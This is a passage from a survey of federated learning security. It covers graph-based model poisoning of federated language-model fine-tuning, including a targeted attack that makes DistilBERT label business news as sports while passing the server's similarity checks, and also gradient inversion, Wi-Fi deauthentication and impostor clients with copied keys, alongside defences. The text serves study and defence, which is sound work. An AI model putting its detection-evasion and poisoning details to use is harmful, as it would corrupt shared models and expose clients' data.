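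If ζ lies between −1 and 1, ζ^t shrinks to zero as training continues. Dividing the remaining terms leaves a limit of (D_a / D) · F_max. For one attacker among six clients that report equal amounts of data, this is a sixth of F_max. But the text under the theorem gives the limit as 2D_a · L_c · d_T / (D − D_a), where L_c bounds how quickly the loss can change. The two expressions do not match, since only the second contains the distance limit d_T.

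The proof has a more serious problem at step 34b. The preceding steps show that each round reduces the loss by at least (η/2) · g², where g is the size of the gradient, a measure of how steep the loss is at the current model. It has also been shown that g is at most G, and step 34b replaces g with G. If η is 0.1, g is 1 and G is 3, the guaranteed reduction is 0.05, but step 34b gives 0.45. The argument needs a lower limit on g instead of the upper limit G.

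An earlier step reverses Jensen's inequality by treating the average of the squares as no larger than the square of the average. For 1 and 3, the average of the squares is 5 and the square of the average is 4. A later step assumes that a convex loss of two models added together cannot exceed the sum of their separate losses. This fails for ½x², a type of term in the support vector machine's loss. The loss at 1 + 1 is 2, but the separate losses add up to 1.

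Oddly, the formula also implies that a modest increase in the attacker's share D_a makes the initial gap disappear faster, because ζ falls as D_a grows.

Even a correct version of the theorem would not show that the attack is harmful, because it gives only an upper bound on the remaining gap, and a gap of zero would satisfy it. Evidence of damage has to come from the experiments.

### Attacks on language-model fine-tuning

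Later work applies the method to federated fine-tuning, in which clients adapt a pretrained language model. To save bandwidth, clients often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it, so each client uploads only those matrices. This also helps an eavesdropper, who has fewer packets to capture. One LoRA configuration for DistilBERT, a language model with 67 million weights, has about 889,000 trainable weights. At four bytes each, they would fill roughly 2,400 ordinary packets, compared with about 180,000 for the full model.

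*Undermining Federated Learning Accuracy in EdgeIoT via Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (2025) stays closer to the original setting and applies the variational attack to connected devices at the edge of the network.

Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models*, gave the attack a narrower goal. Six clients, two of them malicious, trained DistilBERT to sort news articles into four categories. The attackers wanted the model to classify business articles containing words such as "stock" or "profit" as sports. They held back for the first rounds, and fewer than 2% of the targeted articles were misclassified. The rate then rose to 60%. The server checked the cosine similarity of updates against a changing threshold, and the malicious ones passed in all 20 rounds.

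Overall accuracy stayed around 83%, which Cai and colleagues describe as preserved. In the group's next study, however, the same model reached about 92% on the same dataset without an attack. The settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but the attack may have lowered overall accuracy somewhat.

The next study, *Graph Representation-Based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2025), returned to attacks that lower accuracy in general. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) then extended the tests to a second dataset of questions in ten categories and to Qwen2.5, a model with about 500 million weights. Two of the seven clients were malicious in every attacked run below.

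| Study | Model | Task | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | DistilBERT | News, 4 categories | 92.0% | 81.7% |
| November 2025 | Pythia | News, 4 categories | 89.4% | Swings between 25% and 70% |
| May 2026 | DistilBERT | Questions, 10 categories | 70.9% | 63.3% |
| May 2026 | Pythia | Questions, 10 categories | 64.0% | 49.1% |
| May 2026 | Qwen2.5 | Questions, 10 categories | 68.3% | 53.9% |

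On the news task, random guessing would score about 25%, so Pythia was at times useless.

The 2026 study also tested whether training more weights makes a model more vulnerable. DistilBERT's accuracy under attack fell from 63.3% with the smallest matrices to 52.6% when clients trained the whole model, but Qwen2.5's rose from 53.9% to 60.2% as its matrices grew. The study reports accuracy without an attack only for the smallest matrices, so its results don't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of training more weights.

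These studies provide better evidence than the earlier ones that the graph is useful. Their comparison attacks include a simpler one that shifts the average of the overheard updates by a multiple of their standard deviation. In the November 2025 study, this attack reduced DistilBERT's accuracy only to 89.5%, while the graph-based attack reduced it to 81.7%. In 2026, Cai and colleagues found that the graph-based attack did less damage when they removed the graph.

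The 2026 comparison is not entirely fair. The attacker's objective in that study is the global model's loss on an independent test dataset, whereas the simpler attack uses only statistics of the updates, so some of the advantage may come from having labelled examples. A real attacker might be able to collect such examples, since news articles and questions are easy to obtain, but the attack would then require data. The study also assumes that all clients, including the attacker, can see the server's detection thresholds.

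In July 2025, Cai and colleagues trained the autoencoder to produce a graph unlike the original. In 2026, Cai and colleagues instead described training it to copy the original accurately, then using a separate optimisation to make the update harmful. The 2026 version also adjusts the distance penalty in the right direction.

The newer attack is designed to keep its updates about as far from the global update as honest ones are, rather than closer, and it limits how similar they are to honest updates. Without the graph, the malicious updates were about 60% closer to the global update than honest ones and had about 80% higher cosine similarity. Cai and colleagues consider such updates easier to detect. By the same reasoning, the unusually close updates in the 2023 and 2024 studies were easier to detect than those studies concluded.

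The 2026 study plots distances and similarities but does not run a defence that removes updates, so it shows only that the malicious updates blend in on those two measures. Kai Li is an author of both original papers and of all three language-model studies. The code for several of these attacks is public, so independent researchers can test them.

### Defences that look at what a model does

If malicious weights can imitate honest ones, a server can examine the model's behaviour instead. One approach uses heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. The server produces heat maps for each submitted model and passes them to an autoencoder trained on maps from honest models. A map that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly suggests that the model relies on the wrong parts of the image.

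*A Novel Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (2024) introduced a version called LayerCAM-AE. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), who include Li, report that it detected every malicious update with no false alarms on two image datasets, with data distributed both evenly and unevenly. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *GradCAM-AE* that a related method achieved better detection than existing methods on two larger image-recognition networks.

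The perfect scores are encouraging but cover only the attacks and datasets tested. An attacker who knows about the heat maps could try to imitate honest clients' heat maps, just as the 2026 attack added cosine similarity to its constraints. A defender should therefore test the method against attacks designed to evade it. The server also needs suitable images to run through the models and separate access to each client's update.

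Heat maps of images do not transfer directly to language models. For language models, Cai and colleagues proposed in July 2025 that the server build its own graph of similarities between clients and look for small groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble the other clients. The server could then give those groups less weight. This might expose several attackers who work from the same overheard updates, but it would miss a single attacker, who would not form a group.

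## Keeping model updates from listeners

Overheard updates help an attacker build poisoned ones and can also expose clients' training data. Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples, such as photographs or sentences, from an update. Membership inference tests whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data.

### How gradient inversion works

A gradient shows how the model's error changes with each weight, and it sets the direction of each training step. Clients usually send weights instead of gradients, but an eavesdropper can calculate the gradient by subtracting the client's new weights from the global model's and dividing by the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Client B's weight went from 1.00 to 0.80, so with one step and a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient was 2.0. *Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that the attacker must know or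 estimate the learning rate. The attacker also needs the global model from the start of the round, which it can intercept on the download or receive as an enrolled client.

Most attacks then search for data that would have produced the same gradient:

1. The attacker starts from a random image.
2. It uses the global model to calculate the gradient that this image would produce.
3. It compares the result with the client's gradient.
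4. It adjusts the image to bring the two closer, and repeats the process thousands of times.

With some networks, a listener can recover an image exactly without a search. Suppose every pixel feeds into every neuron of the first layer, and only one image in the batch (the examples used in one training step) activates a given neuron. The gradient for each of that neuron's weights is then a pixel value multiplied by a shared factor, and the gradient for its bias, a constant added to the neuron's input, is that factor. For pixels of 0.2 and 0.8 and a factor of 0.5, the weight gradients are 0.10 and 0.40 and the bias gradient is 0.50. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives back both pixels.

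If two images activate the neuron, the division gives a mixture of them. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, describe an attack that can separate such mixtures. It recovers an image from a neuron that no other image activates, then calculates and subtracts what that image contributed to every other neuron. This leaves some of those neurons with only one image, which the attack can recover in the same way. To find an image's label, the attack tries each possible label and keeps the one that reproduces the bias gradient. The same test rejects mixtures, because no label reproduces their bias gradient.

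The table gives the average share of a batch that the attack recovered when the attacker only observed the training.

| Data | 64 examples | 128 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (smartphone motion data) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

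Unusual examples came out first because they activate neurons that few others do, so people whose data stand out are most at risk.

The attacker in these tests was the server, but an eavesdropper who reads both the download and the upload would have the same information. The model had only two layers, and each client took only one training step from random starting weights, so the results describe the start of training. When the attacker could alter the model before the client trained it, one version of the attack recovered 98% of a batch of 300 photographs. An eavesdropper cannot alter the model, but an attacker who poses as the server could.

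### Modern image models leak less

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested the search method under conditions that favoured the attacker, with known labels and a batch of one image. Among five modern image classifiers in their standard form, the attack recovered a partly recognisable picture only from Swin-T, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the result almost entirely to noise. The attack failed completely against three object detectors when clients trained them in the usual way.

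Small design choices could determine whether the attack worked. It succeeded on only one of two versions of ResNet-18, an older image network, though they have the same size and differ mainly in the order of operations inside each block. Both use batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network by their average and spread in the current batch. Clients often upload running averages of these statistics, typically 90% the old value and 10% the new batch's. An attacker who knows the old value can therefore recover the batch's own statistics by multiplying the uploaded value by ten and subtracting nine times the old one. This improved the reconstructions, so an operator who doesn't need the running averages should keep them out of the upload. Leaving them out is not enough on its own, because statistics estimated from similar images also helped the attacker.

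These findings are compatible with the near-perfect recovery in the table, because that recovery requires a type of first layer that most modern image models lack. But Valadi and colleagues tested only one target image per setting and excluded attacks that use a generative model to fill in plausible detail. They also warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

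Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the country's privacy regulator concluded that the uploaded weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. The project used tables of patient data, so the image results have little bearing on it.

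### Local training, compression and noise

Clients usually take many training steps before they upload, which blends the gradients of many examples. Wang and Li (2025) write in *Hear No Evil* that this makes it difficult to separate out the effect of any one example. Even so, *SOMP* (2026) reconstructed film reviews from updates to the language model GPT-2. The recovered text scored 99.1 out of 100 for word overlap with the original after two passes over the client's data, and 95.7 after 20 passes. The learning rate was only 0.0001, so the model may have changed too little between steps to hide much.

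*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested image models that clients fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Each client had 16 images and took two to eight training steps. One attack improved as the number of steps increased, so taking more steps did not defend against it.

Keeping the batch size secret offers little protection either. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, found that an attacker who moderately overestimated it generally did at least as well as one who knew it. Attackers can also combine leakage from several rounds, so tests on a single round may understate the risk. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks of this kind.

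Operators compress updates to save bandwidth, which also removes some information, but they cannot count on it for privacy. In *ARES* (2026), reconstructions from batches of 32 photographs got worse when clients used fewer bits per value or sent a smaller share of the values. *GI-SMN* (2024) still obtained usable images after clients set small gradient values to zero.

Adding noise to model updates protects them if there is enough of it. In the *GI-SMN* tests, noise with a variance below 0.0001 made almost no difference. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that larger amounts severely degraded older attacks, but its own attack uses an image generator to recover pictures despite the noise.

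In a digital upload, error correction either removes the radio channel's noise or fails, so an eavesdropper gets exact values with gaps rather than slightly wrong values throughout. In over-the-air aggregation, the noise stays in the received sum, and *Rethinking Federated Learning Over the Air* (2025) calculates that it reduces leakage.

### Membership inference

Suppose an attacker has a patient's record and wants to know whether a certain clinic treated that patient. The attacker measures the global model's error on the record, then the error of the model the clinic uploads. If the error falls much more than it does for similar records from elsewhere, the clinic probably trained on this one. If the clinic treats only one disease, knowing that the patient was treated there also reveals the diagnosis.

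This attack doesn't reconstruct anything, so a model that resists gradient inversion may still be vulnerable to it. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that non-IID data increase the risk because attackers can exploit the differences between clients' data.

### Protecting updates with TLS

Four protections are in common use or under serious study. The table shows what each reveals when used alone.

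| Protection | What an eavesdropper on the upload gets | What the server gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Size and timing | Every update | Very small |
| Secure aggregation | A masked update | The sum | Extra messages; no checks on single updates |
| Homomorphic encryption | An encrypted update | An encrypted sum | Computation and much larger uploads |
| Differential privacy with noise from clients | A noisy update | Noisy updates | Accuracy |

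TLS should come first because it protects both uploads and downloads with very little overhead. Its current version, TLS 1.3, splits data into records of up to 16 kilobytes and adds 22 bytes to each. A model of 109,000 weights takes up about 436,000 bytes, so the encryption adds roughly 600 bytes, or 0.14%. Setting up the connection takes one extra exchange of messages and usually a few kilobytes.

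The client has to check the server's certificate and refuse to fall back to an unencrypted connection. The operator should also find out where TLS ends. In many data centres it ends at a load balancer, a machine that distributes incoming connections, and the update travels the rest of the way in plaintext unless the operator encrypts it again.

TLS 1.3 normally creates fresh keys for each connection, so an attacker who records encrypted updates cannot decrypt them later by stealing the server's long-term key. For data that must stay private for decades, such as medical records, the operator can add a key exchange designed to withstand quantum computers.

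### Secure aggregation

With TLS, the server can still read every update. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server too, usually with pairwise masks. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its own value, and the other subtracts it from its own. In the three-client example, suppose A and B agree on 0.50, A and C on −0.30, and B and C on 0.70.

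| Client | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | + 0.50 − 0.30 | 1.40 |
| B | 0.80 | − 0.50 + 0.70 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.10 | + 0.30 − 0.70 | 0.70 |

The values sent add up to 3.10, the same as the true values, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. A masked value is then equally likely to be any number in that range, so it reveals nothing about the true one.

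The masks no longer cancel if a client drops out. Without B, the server would get 2.10 for A and C instead of 2.30. In the protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017, clients therefore split their secrets among the others in advance, so that enough of the remaining clients can together remove the leftover masks. The protocol also gives each client a second mask, so a dishonest server cannot expose B's update just by pretending that B dropped out. Masking can require many messages, since 100 clients form 4,950 pairs if every client shares a mask with every other.

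Masks do not protect a client whose partners all belong to the attacker. Suppose the attacker controls A and C. It knows they contributed 1.20 and 1.10, so it can subtract both from the sum of 3.10 to get B's 0.80 without breaking any cryptography. The attacker doesn't have to be the server. If the clients are weighted equally, the next global model contains the average of 1.03, and every enrolled client can multiply it by three to get the sum.

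Fake clients therefore threaten privacy as well as the model. In a round of 100 clients, an attacker who controls 99 recovers the remaining client's update exactly, and one who controls 97 gets the sum of only three honest updates. Requiring a minimum number of participants protects privacy only if enough of them are genuine.

Comparing sums from different rounds can also reveal a client's update. If B takes part in one round but not the next, and the other clients' updates barely change, the difference between the two sums is close to B's update. In practice, updates change from round to round, so the difference is only an estimate.

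*ARES* describes a more direct method, in which a malicious server sends each client a slightly different model, designed so that the clients' gradients end up in separate places and do not mix when the server adds them. Clients can detect the simplest version of this attack by comparing fingerprints of the models they received, as long as the server cannot forge the comparison.

Secure aggregation does not replace TLS, because it leaves the model download readable and clients need authenticated connections to agree on their masks. It also doesn't reliably prevent membership inference, since the sum of the updates can still reveal whether a record was used in training. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that operators typically combine secure aggregation with differential privacy for this reason. Its main security drawback is that the server can no longer inspect individual updates for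 poisoning.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets the server calculate with encrypted numbers. Each client encrypts its value, the server combines the three ciphertexts into an encryption of 3.10, and only someone with the private key can read the result.

If all clients share the decryption key, a single compromised client can decrypt any upload it intercepts, so the uploads still need TLS. It is safer to split the key so that several clients must cooperate to decrypt the sum. Even then, the attacker who controls A and C can subtract their values from the decrypted sum.

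Homomorphic encryption makes uploads larger and requires more computation. Paillier, a widely used scheme for adding encrypted numbers, turns each number into a 512-byte ciphertext when used with a 2,048-bit key. Encrypting 109,000 four-byte weights one at a time would increase the upload from 0.44 to about 56 megabytes. Packing many weights into each ciphertext removes most of this increase, but the computation remains heavy for a small sensor. Homomorphic encryption therefore suits a few hospitals with good connections better than thousands of battery-powered devices.

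### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an attacker sees. The client first clips its update, which means scaling it down if it exceeds a set size, and then adds random noise. The guarantee compares two datasets that differ in one record:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(result without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. With δ at zero and ε at 1, an attacker who starts with even odds on whether a record was used can become at most 73% sure. At an ε of 10 the limit is above 99.99%, so the guarantee gives almost no protection. Each further round uses up some of the privacy budget.

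Noise that each client adds to its own update protects against both eavesdroppers and the server. If the server instead adds noise after combining the updates, the model needs less of it, but an eavesdropper can intercept the uploads without noise. When clients add the noise, the loss of accuracy shrinks as more of them take part, because averaging cancels much of it. For example, if 100 clients each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, an eavesdropper who intercepts one update sees it with all of that noise, but the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.1. In a factory with seven machines as clients, it would be about 0.38.

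### Sending whole models or differences

Maity and Chakrabarti (2025), in *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks*, asked whether the form of a client's update can itself protect the model. If the client sends only the difference between its model and the global model, instead of its whole model, an eavesdropper who intercepts the update must still work out the global model to recover the client's.

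Suppose the eavesdropper knows that the weight starts at 1.00 and hears client B send −0.20. It correctly concludes that B now has 0.80. The server then averages the updates and sends B the new global value of 1.02, but the eavesdropper doesn't hear this transmission. B trains to 0.92 and sends −0.10, and the eavesdropper, still counting from 0.80, arrives at 0.70. Its error grows whenever it misses a change in the global value like this one.

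In the experiment, eight clients trained a small image classifier over 30 rounds, and the eavesdropper intercepted one client's uploads half the time. The client's model reached 55% to 63% accuracy. The eavesdropper's copy stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. If the copy started from the client's first model, its accuracy was 20% to 30%. Even when the eavesdropper intercepted every upload, its copy settled at about 13%.

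For an eavesdropper who hears every upload, the study gives the expected squared error of the copy as:

p(1 − p) · Σ‖r_k‖² + ‖e₀ + p · Σr_k‖²

Here p is the chance that the server selects the client in a round, e₀ is the eavesdropper's initial error, and r_k is its error in round k when estimating how far the new global model lies from the client's old one. An eavesdropper who also reads the downloads knows the starting model and every later change, so e₀ and r_k are both zero and the protection disappears. An enrolled client receives the global model without having to intercept it. An outsider who knows the starting model and intercepts every client's differences could calculate each new global model.

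Maity and Chakrabarti also conclude that sending differences protects better than differential privacy, but they measured how well the eavesdropper's copy of the model classified reconstructed images, which reflects protection of the model more than protection of the data. The images reconstructed from differences showed more detail, such as clearer outlines, than those reconstructed under differential privacy. The differential privacy was also very weak, with an ε of 100, because stricter settings significantly reduced accuracy. Sending differences is a sensible default because it has no downside, but it doesn't keep training data private.

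### Secrecy from the radio channel

Physical-layer secrecy tries to keep a message from an eavesdropper by exploiting a better radio channel to the server, without a shared key. The highest rate at which a client can send secret data is:

C = max(0, log₂(1 + SNR_server) − log₂(1 + SNR_listener))

SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power at each receiver. If it is 15 at the server and 3 at the listener, C is 4 − 2 = 2 bits per channel use (one transmitted symbol). Without secrecy, the client could send 4 bits of its update per symbol. To keep the update secret, it sends 2 bits of the update and 2 random bits, which use up the 2 bits per symbol that the listener can decode. The upload therefore takes twice as long.

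No secret capacity remains if a listener reaches an SNR of 15. In open space, signal power falls with the square of the distance, so a listener 45 metres from the transmitter could do this by moving to within about 20 metres. It could also stay where it is and use a directional antenna that collects five times as much power, or combine the signals from five ordinary receivers, each with an SNR of 3 and independent noise.

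The client needs to know the listener's SNR to choose a safe rate. In *A Finite Blocklength Approach for Wireless Hierarchical Federated Learning*, Zhang, Yang and Dai (2022) studied the link between a local server, which collects updates from nearby users, and a central server. They explicitly assume that the local server knows the eavesdropper's channel perfectly, because the eavesdropper is an active user of the network whom the central server does not trust.

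The network can plausibly know an eavesdropper's signal quality if the eavesdropper is a phone that regularly reports it to the base station. But a dishonest phone can report a worse signal than it has, or its owner can set up a second receiver nearby. An outsider who only listens never transmits, so the network has nothing to measure. A defender should instead assume the best reception an attacker could get from any place it can reach, which often leaves a secrecy capacity of zero.

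Zhang and colleagues' scheme is less sensitive to the listener's position than the simple formula implies, because it uses feedback. The central server sends back its current estimate of the message, and the local server then sends only a correction. Their limit on the share of the message that stays hidden is 1 − log₂(1 + SNR_listener) / n, where n is the message length in bits. For 2,000 bits, it falls only from 99.9% to 99.8% as the listener's SNR rises from 3 to 15. The result assumes that the channels stay constant during the transmission and that the two servers know the same random sequence beforehand. If that sequence has to stay secret, the servers already share a secret they could use for ordinary encryption.

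### Artificial noise

A defender can deliberately worsen a listener's reception by transmitting artificial noise. The noise can come from a separate friendly jammer or from a transmitter with several antennas, which can make it cancel out at the server but not elsewhere. If a listener with an SNR of 15 receives artificial noise four times as strong as its receiver noise, its SNR drops to 3 and the client regains 2 bits per symbol.

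The cancellation has to be accurate, because if the artificial noise that reaches the server is as strong as the server's receiver noise, the server's SNR halves to 7.5 and the secret rate falls to about 1.1 bits. A listener very close to the server may benefit from the same cancellation, and one with several antennas may be able to filter out the jammer. In over-the-air aggregation, clients can instead coordinate their noise so that it cancels in the sum, as *Over-the-Air Federated Learning with Privacy Protection via Correlated Additive Perturbations* (2022) proposes.

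### Covert transmission

Covert transmission conceals the fact that a client is sending anything, whereas encryption and physical-layer secrecy conceal only the content. Xie, Kang and colleagues (2021) proposed covert uploads in *Securing Federated Learning*. In their scheme, a friendly jammer transmits continuously so that the attacker cannot tell a weak upload from a change in the noise.

Covertness is measured by adding the rate at which the attacker misses real uploads to the rate at which it reports uploads that did not happen. Guessing gives a total of 1. Xie and colleagues required a total of at least 0.9, so the attacker could do only slightly better than guessing.

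One simulation placed 50 devices, a jammer and one attacker at random in a square 500 metres wide. Stricter covertness requirements slowed the training rounds because the devices had to transmit at lower power. The server paid the jammer for its power, and cutting that budget from $30 to $10 also slowed the rounds, while covertness stayed about the same. Hiding from several attackers would be harder. A real operator would also need permission to transmit noise across the whole band, which regulators restrict because it disrupts other users.

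Xie and colleagues argue that covert transmission has less overhead than cryptography and protects against more attacks, because most attacks begin with eavesdropping. The point about overhead is fair for homomorphic encryption but not for TLS, which adds little to the work of training a model. Covert transmission also doesn't stop a compromised client from poisoning the model, since that requires no eavesdropping.

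### When radio-level secrecy adds to encryption

For ordinary digital uploads, radio-level secrecy adds little to correctly configured TLS. Radio-level secrecy protects only the wireless link, so it doesn't stop an attacker who diverts traffic at the Wi-Fi access point or an insider at the mobile operator. TLS protects against both, and it works no matter how close the eavesdropper is.

Covert transmission is useful when the timing of uploads is itself sensitive, for example when a drone's signal would reveal its position. It would need a purpose-built radio system, because ordinary 5G sends unencrypted scheduling grants that reveal upload times.

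Physical-layer secrecy could protect long-lived data from an attacker who records uploads now and hopes to break the encryption later, since the attacker cannot decrypt bits it never received. This requires the operator to control the surroundings well enough to limit reception, perhaps on a large fenced site with low-power transmitters. Radio-level methods matter most in over-the-air aggregation, because TLS cannot encrypt signals that have to add up in the air.

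## Stopping an attacker from taking a client's place

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or changing updates, but it does not help if an attacker can log in as a client. Federated systems commonly identify a client by its private key, a secret number stored on the device, so anyone with a copy of the key can log in as that client.

Sabo and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with such a copy, using the small ground computers that stood in for drones in their federation. The attacker first forces a client off the Wi-Fi network, then connects to the training server with that client's key.

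### Forcing a client off Wi-Fi

Wi-Fi devices join and leave a network by exchanging messages called management frames. One of these, the deauthentication frame, signals that a connection is over. A client sends it when it leaves, and an access point sends it when it shuts down.

Unless the network protects these frames, nothing in them proves who sent them. An attacker can listen for a client's hardware address, then send a forged frame that appears to come from the client or the access point. Schepers, Ranganathan and Vanhoef note in *On the Robustness of Wi-Fi Deauthentication Countermeasures* (2022) that devices for doing this cost less than $10.

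Sabo and colleagues attacked two groups of clients. One had ten Raspberry Pi computers, with a PC as the server. The other had seven Nvidia Jetsons, which are small computers with a graphics processor, and an eighth Jetson as the server. Both groups trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for ten rounds using Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning. On the Pis, the attack disconnected 20% of the clients in round 5, and the share rose in steps to 80% in round 8. On the Jetsons, the share peaked at 60% in round 7.

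| Clients | Data | Loss (percentage points) | Final accuracy with attack | Final accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi | Evenly mixed | 7.20 | 49.80% | 57.00% |
| Raspberry Pi | Non-IID | 15.75 | 39.63% | 55.38% |
| Jetson | Evenly mixed | 2.30 | 71.10% | 73.40% |
| Jetson | Non-IID | 7.86 | 68.41% | 76.27% |

Accuracy fell more with non-IID data, probably because the missing clients had examples that the others lacked. At worst, with only two of the ten Pis still connected, accuracy was 18.07 points lower than in the run without an attack.

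Sabo and colleagues suggest that faster hardware made the Jetsons more resilient, but the Jetsons also faced a shorter and weaker attack. The smallest loss, 2.30 points, may be partly chance. Without an attack, the Jetsons scored 2.87 points higher on non-IID data than on evenly mixed data, a bigger difference than that loss and the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers call for repeated trials.

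In a separate run, Sabo and colleagues removed the two Pis that held the most images of two particular classes. Together these clients had about 31% of the training data. Final accuracy fell by 3.61 points, and the model needed seven rounds instead of four to reach about 50%. They conclude that removing such "expert" clients does more harm than removing random clients with the same amount of data, but they report no random removal for comparison. They also report only overall accuracy, so their warning that an attacker could stop a drone swarm from recognizing one type of vehicle is plausible but untested.

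None of these losses depends on forged frames in particular. Jamming the same clients for the same rounds should do similar damage.

### Returning with a copied key

The second stage used five Pis as clients and a sixth as the impostor, which held a copy of Client 2's key. All traffic used TLS. To log in, a client signed the current time with its private key, and the server checked the signature against a list of approved public keys.

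While Client 2 was connected, the server refused the impostor, because Flower allows only one active session per key. The outcome was different once Client 2 had gone:

1. In round 1, all five clients trained normally.
2. In round 2, Client 2 returned its training result but dropped out before the evaluation, in which clients test the new global model. The server recorded one failure.
3. In round 3, four clients trained. The impostor connected, received the global model and joined the evaluation.
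4. In rounds 4 and 5, the impostor sent an update each time, and the server included both in the average.

The server logged no security alert. The impostor got in about 58 seconds after the disconnection, or roughly one round, since the five rounds took 292 seconds. An attacker may face a similar wait elsewhere, because Flower keeps a silent client's session open for a while. The server treats a client as offline after about a minute without a signal, according to pan-h in *Issue*, a support thread on Flower's forum.

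The test has three limits. The researchers had left management-frame protection off, which they acknowledge is why the forged frames worked. They also assumed that the attacker already had the client's key. Forcing a client off Wi-Fi does not reveal its key, so the attacker would have to get it from a captured device, the supply chain, an insider or a careless set-up process. Finally, the impostor did not try to poison the model, and training continued to improve after it joined. The test therefore shows that the server accepts an impostor's updates, but not how much damage they could do.

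The attacker does not always need the first stage, forcing the client to disconnect. If the attacker took the key from a crashed drone, that drone is already offline. Forced disconnection matters when someone has copied the key from a device that still works, for example during manufacture or maintenance.

### Comparing the defences

Sabo and colleagues did not test any defences against the takeover, so the table below is based on how each defence works and how their attack proceeded. The last column covers an attacker who has the client's device, or runs software on it, instead of having a copy of its key.

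| Defence | Forced disconnection | Impostor with a copied key | Attacker on the real device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected management frames | Stops forged frames | Has to wait for another dropout | No effect |
| Key in secure hardware | No effect | Stopped | No effect |
| Remote attestation | No effect | Stopped if tied to the hardware | Detected if approved software has changed |
| Fresh proof on reconnection | No effect | Stopped if the copy is out of date | No effect |
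| Revocation | No effect | Stopped once the operator knows | Stopped once the operator knows |
| Quarantine | May prolong the absence | Delayed | Delayed after a dropout |
| Joined radio and training logs | Detected | Detected if forged frames came first | No effect |

### Protected management frames

Protected management frames use keys that the client and access point agree on when they connect. According to the Wi-Fi Alliance, these frames carry an integrity check, and those addressed to a single device are also encrypted. An attacker without the keys cannot produce a valid deauthentication frame.

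The protection also applies when an attacker asks to join under a connected client's address. The access point temporarily rejects the request and sends the connected client an encrypted query. If the client answers, the access point keeps the existing connection.

Carbajal and Akbarfam (2026), in *A Software-Defined Testbed for Quantifying Deauthentication Resilience in Modern Wi-Fi Networks*, measured the effect with three clients and five runs per setting. The attack disconnected every client on open networks, on the obsolete WPA1 and on WPA2 without frame protection, typically in less than 0.3 seconds. It disconnected none on WPA2 with frame protection or on WPA3, which requires it. Frame protection would very likely have stopped the first stage of the drone attack, so the impostor would have had to jam Client 2 or wait for it to lose its connection some other way.

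Frame protection adds no overhead, but old equipment may not support it. An access point can make it optional, which leaves clients without support exposed, or required, which prevents them from connecting. Sabo and colleagues note that some development boards for connected devices lack working support even when their hardware is capable of it.

Adoption has been slow. Schepers and colleagues cite surveys from late 2021 in which 4.84% of encrypted networks supported frame protection and 0.01% required it. A 2026 conference talk, *WPA3 Deployment Challenges*, puts WPA3 at roughly 10% of networks but marks the figure with a question mark. An operator whose clients are phones on home Wi-Fi therefore cannot assume the protection is on.

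Schepers and colleagues found ways to disconnect any client from both Personal and Enterprise networks despite management frame protection. The keys it uses do not exist until a client has finished connecting, so forged frames can still interrupt a connection attempt. The protection they studied also leaves out beacons, the messages in which an access point announces its network. In one attack, a forged beacon with an impossible channel width made Linux devices disconnect.

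The study's code page, *wifi deauthentication*, lists patches for some of these flaws in Google's Pixel phones and in two widely used Wi-Fi programs. Schepers and colleagues also propose that a device that receives a deauthentication frame while connecting should start a timer and give up only if the connection makes no further progress. Their modified access point withstood the attack.

### Keys that stay in the hardware

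The impostor succeeded because it had a copy of Client 2's private key, which was stored as an ordinary file. A secure chip can generate a private key internally and sign messages with it without releasing the key. If Client 2's key had been in such a chip, there would have been no key file to copy to the sixth Pi.

Every client also needs its own key. If several share one, a single theft exposes them all, and the operator cannot block the thief without blocking the honest clients. The set-up process can undo this separation. Flower's guide to authenticating clients, *Authenticate SuperNodes*, provides a script that creates the keys for the server and all the clients in one folder, but recommends it only for prototypes. If an operator copied the whole folder to every device, one captured drone would expose the whole fleet's keys. Generating each key on its own device and sending only the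 public half to the server is safer.

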